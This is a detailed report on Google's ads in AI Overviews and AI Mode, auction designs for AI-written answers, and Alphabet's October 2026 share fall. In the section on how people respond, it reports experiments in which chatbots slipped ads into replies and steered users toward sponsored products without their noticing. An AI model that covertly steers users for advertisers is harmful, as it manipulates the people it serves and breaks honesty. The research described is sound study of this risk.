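| Ads around an AI Overview | Above or below the summary | More than 200 markets |
| Ads inside an AI Overview | Within the summary | 12 countries, in English (July 2026) |
| Ads in AI Mode | Within or beside the answer | US, and 10 more countries from October 2026 |
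| Multiturn ads | AI Mode's replies to follow-up questions | US, from autumn 2026 |
| Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers | AI Mode, with text written by Gemini | In testing (May 2026) |
| Direct Offers | Discounts shown in AI Mode | Pilot since January 2026 |

Ads around an Overview go through the same auction as before, according to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*.

To appear inside an Overview, an ad must win the auction and suit both the question and the AI-written text. Google's example is someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The Overview suggests vacuuming the pool, which gives Google a reason to show an ad for pool vacuums. Few advertisers would have thought to bid on a question about green water, so AI answers could let Google sell ads on searches that used to earn nothing.

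The limited evidence from outside Google suggests that ads inside AI Overviews were rare at first. PPC Land's *Google quietly expands AI Overview ads to 11 countries without fanfare* reports that the advertising software company Adthena found 13 such ads on 25,000 results pages in November 2025, or about one per 1,900 pages. Google has since expanded the format, so the figure is probably out of date.

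Google also doesn't show ads inside AI Overviews for finance, healthcare, gambling and several other sensitive subjects. Financial companies pay some of the highest prices per click in search advertising. They can still buy places above or below an Overview, but AI Mode has no ordinary results page around the answer, so a similar exclusion there would cost Google more.

Google automatically enters advertisers' existing campaigns for ad space in AI Overviews if they let it match ads to searches beyond the exact keywords they chose. Advertisers can't target Overviews, opt out of them or see separate results for them. A shop that suspects clicks from Overviews lead to fewer sales than other clicks therefore can't compare the two in its Google Ads reports. It can lower its bids everywhere or rely on Google's automated bidding to adjust for any difference.

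Google (2025) introduced ads in AI Mode in May 2025, in *More opportunities for your business on Google Search*. A year later, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of two formats in which Gemini writes part of the ad. Conversational Discovery ads respond to a specific question, such as how to make a house smell like a spa. Highlighted Answers place an ad in a list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip.

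Both formats carry a "Sponsored" label and a product explanation that Google calls "independent". The advertiser may have no control over the explanation, but Google writes it and earns money if the reader clicks. Highlighted Answers pose the greater risk to trust, because the ad appears among suggestions that the reader presumably thinks are unpaid.

Google supported the announcement with a survey in which 75% of people said AI Mode helped them make faster, more confident decisions. The research company Ipsos surveyed 13,189 online shoppers for Google, all of whom already used AI Overviews or AI Mode for shopping. The survey therefore left out people who had tried these tools and stopped using them. The result is also about AI Mode in general, so it doesn't show what people think of the new ads.

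Direct Offers instead show a discount to someone already comparing products. Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal took part in the pilot. In May Google said it would soon let brands combine several promotions, and that Booking and Expedia would be able to make offers while people plan trips. Travel is a useful test because hotel searches are among those whose loss would hurt Google most. Shoppers can also now pay without leaving Google. If many do, clicks will become a poorer measure of what these ads are worth.

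### The expansion of October 2026

On 28 October, the day of Alphabet's third-quarter results, Google extended ads in AI Mode to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. It planned to add Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom by the end of the year. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode ads* that all ten countries got ads inside AI Overviews in December 2025, along with Indonesia. Google seems to be reusing a list of markets where it can sell ads in English. The expansion to Brazil and Mexico will test whether it can also sell them in other languages.

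Ads in AI Mode now run in the United States and ten newly added countries, out of the more than 200 countries and territories that have the product. The gap is probably smaller in money than that count suggests, because the United States alone provides nearly half of Alphabet's revenue. A change in how many ads Americans see could easily matter more than the ten new countries combined.

Google announced such a change on the same day. Multiturn ads appear in replies to follow-up questions, which until then had apparently carried none. Barry Schwartz, who edits the news site Search Engine Roundtable, tried AI Mode on 6 November and found two ads under a follow-up answer and more on the third and fourth follow-ups (Schwartz 2026, *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*). His test confirms that the ads exist, but one person's questions can't show how common they are.

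Suppose the average conversation has four questions and Google shows ads on 15% of the answers that can carry them. In 100 conversations, it would show ads on 15 answers if only the first answer in each conversation could carry them, and on 60 if all four could. The increase could be larger because people are more likely to be ready to buy by the fourth question, but Google may show fewer ads to avoid annoying them.

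### What Google has left out

Google's claim about similar click rates covers only the items in AI Mode's product lists. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, doubted that it holds for text links, because product listings have large pictures that attract clicks. The comparison also depends on where the items appear. If Google puts sponsored items first, an equal click rate could mean that people like them less than the others.

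More importantly, the claim doesn't compare AI Mode with traditional search. Even if people clicked on ads equally often in both, AI Mode could earn much less, as in this invented example.

| Per 1,000 queries | Traditional search | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pages or answers with ads | 250 | 150 |
| Ads on each | 3 | 2 |
| Ads shown | 750 | 300 |
| Click rate | 4% | 4% |
| Paid clicks | 30 | 12 |
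| Cost-per-click | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Revenue per query | 4.5¢ | 1.8¢ |

In this example, AI Mode earns 60% less even though each ad performs just as well, so Google could close the gap by showing more ads. If the cause were a lower click rate or lower prices, showing more of the same ads would help less and might drive users away. Google has said that AI Mode earns less, but has not said which of these is the cause.

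Google also reports that people in its own research didn't mind the ads and found them very relevant. It doesn't say how many people took part or what it asked them. A better test would show ads to a random half of AI Mode users for several months, then check whether they used Google less than the other half did. Google may well have run such a test, and the results could be what Schindler meant by "encouraging".

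### How an auction for AI-written answers could work

An ordinary search auction sells fixed places on a page, but when a model writes the answer, an ad's position, length and wording can all vary. Researchers therefore first have to decide what advertisers are bidding for.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over the text of an answer. Each advertiser supplies its own language model, and a higher bid moves the next token closer to what that model would have written. *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction that decides how prominent each ad should be, after which a language model writes a summary of the ads to match. Many of these researchers worked at Google, but Google hasn't said that it uses either design.

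Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) proposed a third approach in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their system holds a separate auction for each part of the answer, such as a paragraph. It looks up relevant ads much as AI Mode looks up web pages, and scores each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by a measure of relevance. Ads with higher scores are more likely to win, but the choice is partly random. The model then writes that part of the answer with the winning ad in it.

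The example below uses the chance of a click to measure relevance. The first two bidders are the shoe shops from the earlier example of an ordinary auction, and the third is an insole maker.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shop | $3 | 2% | 6¢ | 30% |
| Rival shop | $2 | 5% | 10¢ | 50% |
| Insole maker | $1 | 4% | 4¢ | 20% |

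The scores add up to 20 cents, and each advertiser's chance of winning is its share of that total. To pick a winner, the system multiplies each score by a random number from a distribution that produces exactly these chances. If the random numbers are 2.5 for the first shop, 0.9 for the rival and 1.5 for the insole maker, the scores become 15, 9 and 6 cents, and the first shop wins.

If the user clicks, the shop pays the lowest bid that would still have won with the same random numbers. The shop had to beat 9 cents, which a bid of $1.80 would match ($1.80 × 2% × 2.5), so it pays $1.80 rather than the $3 it bid.

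This price gives advertisers no reason to bid anything other than what a click is worth to them. If a click is worth $3 to the shop, bidding $2 would not have lowered the price, and bidding $1.50 would have lost a click worth having. If a click were worth only $1.50, bidding $3 would have won it at a loss of 30 cents. This holds whatever the random numbers are, so advertisers don't need to guess them.

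In this example, the randomness nearly halves revenue for the company that runs the auction. In an ordinary auction, the rival shop would always win and pay $1.20 a click, which brings in 6 cents per answer on average. The random version brings in about 3.1 cents with the same bids. But it gives smaller advertisers some exposure, and a long answer is less likely to promote the same shop in every paragraph. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that their rule maximizes a measure of welfare that rewards fairness as well as value to advertisers. A company under pressure to earn more from AI answers might not want to give up revenue for fairness.

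*Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2025), by Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, deals with ads inserted into a finished answer. The top place on a results page is usually best for every ad, but the best place in an answer depends on what the surrounding text is about.

Suppose an answer has one paragraph about flat feet and another about wet trails, and two advertisers each bid $2 a click. An insole ad has a 5% chance of a click in the first paragraph and 4% in the second. A shoe ad has a 4% chance in the first and 1% in the second. Putting the insole ad first and the shoe ad second produces 12 cents of expected value (10 + 2). Swapping them produces 16 cents (8 + 8). The auction therefore has to compare whole arrangements rather than fill the places one at a time.

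Comparing arrangements takes a lot of computing if the system has to write a new answer for each one. *LLM-Auction* (2025) tries to avoid this by training the model to take bids into account as it writes, so it needs to produce only one answer. This saves computing but lets advertisers' bids directly influence what the model writes. Google's published rules for AI Overviews are much closer to the design by Balseiro and colleagues, because they require the ad to suit the answer.

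### How people respond to ads in AI answers

Experiments suggest that ads in a chatbot's own words can be very persuasive and that people often miss them. In *"Ads that Talk Back"*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked personalized product ads into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and preferred replies with hidden ads to replies without any. When the researchers disclosed the advertising, people tended not to click on the notice, and some tried to change their ad settings by asking the chatbot instead.

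*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how advertising in AI answers affects people's choices. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". With ordinary search placement, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did.

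Most participants didn't realize the chatbot was steering them, and adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect. If these results hold for other products, an ad inside an AI answer could be worth more to an advertiser than one beside a list of links. AI Mode could then earn more than its low earnings suggest.

But choosing a book is a low-stakes decision, and people may resist more when they are spending hundreds of dollars of their own money. The chatbot was also actively selling, whereas most of Google's ads are separate, labeled items. Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers come closer to what the experiment tested. Neither study followed people long enough to see whether they would stop using a chatbot after discovering that it had been steering them, a risk that could outweigh the extra sales for Google.

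### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It labeled the ads, placed them below the answer, and said they would not influence what ChatGPT wrote. This is a more cautious approach than Highlighted Answers because the ads stay outside the recommendations.

The Information reported that OpenAI was asking early advertisers for about $60 per thousand ad views in ChatGPT, or 6 cents per view. That is more than the 4 to 5 cents Google earns from an average search, counting searches with no ads. But large brands often pay extra to try something new, and the price doesn't show whether the ads sold anything.

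In late March Reuters reported that the trial had reached an annual revenue rate of more than $100 million in six weeks. That was about 0.04% of Alphabet's Search and other revenue. At $60 per thousand views, it implies about 4.6 million ad views a day, or one for every 550 of the 2.5 billion daily prompts ChatGPT was receiving in mid-2025. The trial covered only some US users, so they must have seen ads more often than this average. Still, the early results suggest that chatbot ads can sell at a high price yet earn little per question, because most questions have no ad.

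AI Mode may be in a similar position, but Google has more advertising revenue to lose. OpenAI had no advertising business before the trial, so nearly all the trial's revenue was new. An ad that Google sells in AI Mode may only replace one it would have sold on an ordinary results page.

### The missing AI Mode button

In early November 2026 several websites suggested that Google might be retreating from AI Mode because it earned too little. They relied on one screenshot from Len Raleigh, who runs a marketing firm. He posted on X on 30 October that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google in a private Chrome window, but he called it "just a test" and said he still had AI Mode on other machines.

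Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar*, wrote that Google was "supposedly" running the test and that he couldn't reproduce it. Rijo found that Search Engine Roundtable's own daily summary left out this caution, and that NewsBytes reported the test as fact the next day and gave a purpose for it without citing a source. Steele (2026), in *Google spent months pushing AI mode*, connected the sighting to a "$500 million drop" in Alphabet's value. The actual drop was about $482 billion.

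Even if many people had found the button missing, that would be weak evidence of a retreat, because Google often moves the entrances to AI Mode. It began testing a button in the homepage search bar in June 2025. *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google was testing another on the results page six weeks before Raleigh's post. Such tests will sometimes show people a version without the button, whether or not Google is happy with AI Mode's earnings.

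A second report, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026), appeared on 13 November. It described a test in which the results page had no AI Mode tab and AI Overviews had no box for follow-up questions. This makes it more likely that Google was measuring what happens when fewer people enter AI Mode, but it doesn't show what Google would do with the results.

A week later, Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, announced a new desktop homepage for users worldwide, with a sidebar for returning to recent AI searches. Mehta (2026), in *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button*, reported that Google also added buttons for three Gemini features and removed the traditional "Google Search" button.

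## What investors and analysts concluded

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on the evening of 28 October 2026. The next day its Class A shares fell 12.6% to $283.82, taking about $482 billion off the company's market value. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, noted that the shares' largest one-day fall since the 2004 listing had previously been 11.6%, in March 2020.

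A share price already reflects the results investors expect, so it moves when results differ from forecasts. The forecasts below are analyst averages that 赵 reported.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search and other revenue | $64.85 billion | $63.35 billion |
| YouTube advertising revenue | $11.4 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Google Cloud revenue | $29.1 billion | $30.7 billion |
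| Operating income | $43.2 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Earnings per share | $2.99 | $2.12 |
| Cash from operations | $53.9 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $55.8 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$3.5 billion | −$9.1 billion |

The average forecasts differ a little between sources. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), for example, gives about $3.01 for earnings per share and $29.57 billion for Cloud revenue.

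Search grew 12% when analysts expected 15%, and missed its forecast by $1.5 billion, or 2.3%. Gene Munster, a veteran technology investor, pointed out that Search had been beating expectations since March 2025. The 12% growth disappointed investors in 2026, but they had been pleased with the same rate in the second quarter of 2025.

Earnings per share missed analysts' forecasts by much more, 87 cents, but mostly because of the loss on Alphabet's shareholdings, which is unrelated to Search. That loss lowered earnings by about 54 cents a share, more than half of the miss if analysts had expected no gain or loss.

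The miss in operating income is more informative. Revenue after traffic acquisition costs was $111.2 billion, almost exactly the forecast, because Cloud made up for weak advertising. Operating income was still $2.6 billion below forecast, so Alphabet's other costs must have been roughly $2.5 billion higher than analysts expected. The $1.0 billion of EU fines may account for some of that. Investors learned of these higher costs on the same evening as the slowdown in Search growth.

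### What a one-day fall can show

The $482 billion loss is about 320 times the revenue missing from Search. It is the drop in what investors would pay for all of Alphabet's future profits, not a measure of what AI answers cost the company in that quarter or any other.

A standard formula shows how a small piece of news can have such a large effect. If a business produces cash that grows at a steady rate forever, then:

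Value = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the yearly gain investors demand for holding the shares. Suppose a company will produce $100 in cash next year, investors require 9%, and they expect growth of 5%. The company is then worth $2,500. If they lower their growth forecast to 4.4%, it is worth $2,174, which is 13% less, even though next year's cash hasn't changed. Raising the required return from 9% to 9.6% would have the same effect, so the price alone can't show whether investors expect less growth or see more risk.

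The fall seems to have been about Alphabet rather than the market. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, and that the index would have risen too without Alphabet. Interest rates on US government debt also fell, which normally helps share prices.

The fall shows that investors became less optimistic about Alphabet, but they could be wrong, and AI Mode could still turn out to earn a great deal.

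### Why the fall can't be divided up

Investors had just received other bad news, although some headlines blamed AI search for the whole fall. Free cash flow was more negative than analysts expected, and Ashkenazi had warned of higher capital expenditure in 2027. YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9.2%, below the 10% that some investors treat as a psychological threshold, according to 赵. EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) also cited the purchase commitments, of which $802.1 billion run over several years.

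Some of these probably mattered less than others. SpaceX's shares trade publicly, so investors could estimate much of the loss on Alphabet's shareholdings before the company reported it. Capital expenditure in the quarter was lower than analysts expected, and Alphabet didn't change its plan for 2026. If analysts left the $5.2 billion payment of the Android fine out of their forecasts, that would explain nearly all of the gap between forecast and actual free cash flow.

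None of this shows how much of the $482 billion loss was due to Search. All the news came out within a few hours, so the share price reflected its combined effect. Cloud's results were much better than analysts expected and should have raised the price, so the bad news alone may have reduced Alphabet's value by more than $482 billion.

Investors can tolerate heavy spending on data centres if Search is growing 17% a year and can pay for them, but they have more reason to worry if that growth is fading. The damage from slower Search growth therefore depends on how much Alphabet is spending, so there is no single correct way to split the total between slower growth and higher spending.

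Companies normally publish their figures before the call with analysts, so the timing of a drop in the share price might help a little to show what caused it. A sharp drop just after Schindler mentioned AI Mode's lower monetization would suggest that his remark mattered. But traders were still working through the figures when he spoke, and his remark also explained a shortfall they had already seen.

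### How analysts interpreted the results

Munster wrote that a miss with no one-off causes could revive the fear that generative AI and personalized bots will slow Search's growth. Google cited one-off causes, including exchange rates and the World Cup, so the quarter was ambiguous by his test.

Bank of America analysts Justin Post and Nitin Bansal tried to separate those causes. They estimated that Search growth, excluding currency movements, slowed by three percentage points from the previous quarter, and that a tougher comparison with 2025 explains two of the three. That leaves one point, or about $0.6 billion of quarterly revenue, for AI Mode, the World Cup and the Asian retailers together. If they are right, AI's additional effect in the third quarter was small.

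Their account of Google's explanation differs slightly from other reporters'. According to Lichtenberg, they say the shift of traffic to AI Overviews slows growth slightly, and that the effect is "likely bigger" outside the United States, where Google has only begun to add advertising to the summaries. Schindler's remark about lower monetization, however, was about AI Mode.

Mark Shmulik of Bernstein Research asked whether AI interfaces and agents were affecting more of the queries that earn money. This is more useful to know than how many queries AI handles, because a minority of searches earns most of the money. Pichai said commercial queries were growing, but they could still earn less if more of them end in an AI answer, so his remark leaves the question open.

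Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, called the quarter a moment of truth. He thought Pichai would have to find the right way to earn money from AI or risk losing Alphabet's lead in several of its main businesses. He also argued that heavy spending was hurting Alphabet more than its competitors, mainly because of its effect on revenue. That argument seems weak for Cloud, where the spending helped revenue double, but more plausible for Search, given AI Mode's lower earnings.

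Ethan Feller of Zacks Investment Research was more optimistic. He described the results as a setback in the AI boom rather than the end of it, and took Cloud's 103% growth as proof of demand. He thought that whether the setback spread would depend on what the other large cloud companies reported that week. But his evidence is about businesses that rent computing power, and it doesn't show that people will click on advertisements in AI Mode. Feller could therefore be right about AI even if Monteiro is right about Search.

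Two academics disagreed in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026). Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because otherwise somebody else would, and that people who rely on AI Overviews aren't clicking on ads. His claim about ads goes further than the evidence, since Agarwal and Sen's experiment found about the same number of ad clicks with and without Overviews. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the fall in Alphabet's stock an overreaction. He expected Google to find a way to make money from AI answers, as it had with earlier products, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable search revenue to rely on.

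Jeffrey Wlodarczak, who runs the research firm Pivotal, predicted that "the bears", meaning investors who expect the shares to fall, would call this the first quarter in which AI seriously hurt Search.

### Bank of America's valuation of Search

Post calculated that Alphabet's share price valued its core search business at only about 10 times its yearly earnings. Lichtenberg compared this with 18.7 times for the S&P 500 and 13 times for energy companies, the cheapest sector in the market. Post was describing what the market price implied, although Lichtenberg's headline presented the figure as the bank's own valuation. Post kept his "Buy" rating, which means he thought the price was too low.

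Nobody can buy shares in Search alone, so analysts have to work out its price indirectly. They subtract the estimated value of Cloud, YouTube and the other businesses from Alphabet's market value, then divide the remainder by Search's estimated earnings. In an invented example, Alphabet is worth 100 and Search earns 4 a year.

| Estimated value of everything except Search | Value left for Search | Multiple of Search's earnings |
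|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 7.5 |

The more an analyst thinks Cloud is worth, the cheaper Search looks. According to Lichtenberg, most of the difference between Search's multiple of 10 and the whole company's 19 comes from the value Bank of America gives to Cloud. Search's multiple also depends on an estimate of its earnings and on the bank's forecast that Alphabet will sell $75 billion of its TPU chips to outside customers in 2027. If those sales fall short, the other businesses are worth less than the bank assumes, and the market is valuing Search more highly than it seems.

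Taken at face value, a multiple of 10 implies that investors expect Search to stop growing or to shrink. The formula above gives the growth rate that would justify each multiple, assuming that investors require a 9% return and that a business can pay out all its earnings as cash.

| | Price as a multiple of earnings | Implied growth per year, forever |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 18.7 | 3.7% |
| Energy companies | 13 | 1.3% |
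| Google Search | 10 | −1% |

Search would also be worth 10 times its 2027 earnings if investors expected the decline to start later, with profit growing 10% a year in 2028 and 2029, then shrinking by about 3.5% a year. That would fit a business that is still growing but that investors expect chatbots to weaken in the 2030s.

The implied decline depends heavily on how much of its earnings Search is assumed to keep as cash. If Search had to put 30% of its earnings into new data centres, a multiple of 10 would imply growth of 2% a year. So the low valuation could reflect the cost of running AI search as much as a fear of losing advertising.

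Post cut his price target, his estimate of what the shares should reach, from $430 to $380. He lowered the multiple of earnings he would pay for the shares from 27 to 24, citing slower growth in Search, which has high profit margins. Dividing each target by its multiple gives earnings of about $15.90 a share before the results and $15.80 after. If he set the targets this way, he hardly changed his profit forecast and mainly became less willing to pay for profits far in the future.

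### Revised targets and the shares since October

On 20 October, before the results, 52 of 56 firms recommended the shares and the other four were neutral, according to Williams (2026), in *Alphabet Inc. (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Has Consensus Price Target of $425.04*. Cantor Fitzgerald then lowered its target from $420 to $350 but kept its positive rating, according to Sanders (2026), in *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Stock Gets Price Target Trim from Cantor Fitzgerald*.

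These revised price targets add little information beyond the fall in the share price. Post lowered his target by about 12%, nearly matching the fall in the shares, and Cantor Fitzgerald lowered its target by 17%. Both new targets were still more than 20% above the share price, so the advice to clients changed little.

The shares at first recovered to around $300 in November, according to the German commentary *Alphabet Aktie* (2026). Then they fell again. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 6.08% to $272.17* (2026) records a drop from $295.89 to $270.10 within 24 hours on 19 and 20 November. Another German report, *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026), gives the month's low as $238.05, which was 16% below the 29 October close and about 27% below the price before the results.

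The later fall is weaker evidence about Search than the first, because shares in other AI companies were falling too. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) describes a selloff in AI stocks that left the S&P 500 down about 3% for November. Anthropic's shares had dropped below their IPO price.

McIntyre (2026) argued in *Alphabet Is Most Beat Down AI Company* that Alphabet still did worse than the other large AI companies. He treated the damage to Search as "old news" and listed newer worries, including wasted spending on data centres and users switching to Anthropic's Claude. He also thought Apple might come to rely less on Gemini, which it pays Google about $1 billion a year to use in Siri. The fee is only about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue, but losing access to Apple's users could matter more.

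The shares rose about 7% on 30 November. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) ("Google catches up in the AI race") linked the rise to Google's progress against its AI rivals. By 1 December the shares had recovered about 15% from their low, to roughly $274, but were still about 16% below their price before the results. The next day Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares fell 2.7%. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) attributed the fall to new AI investment plans, which had revived investors' concerns about spending.
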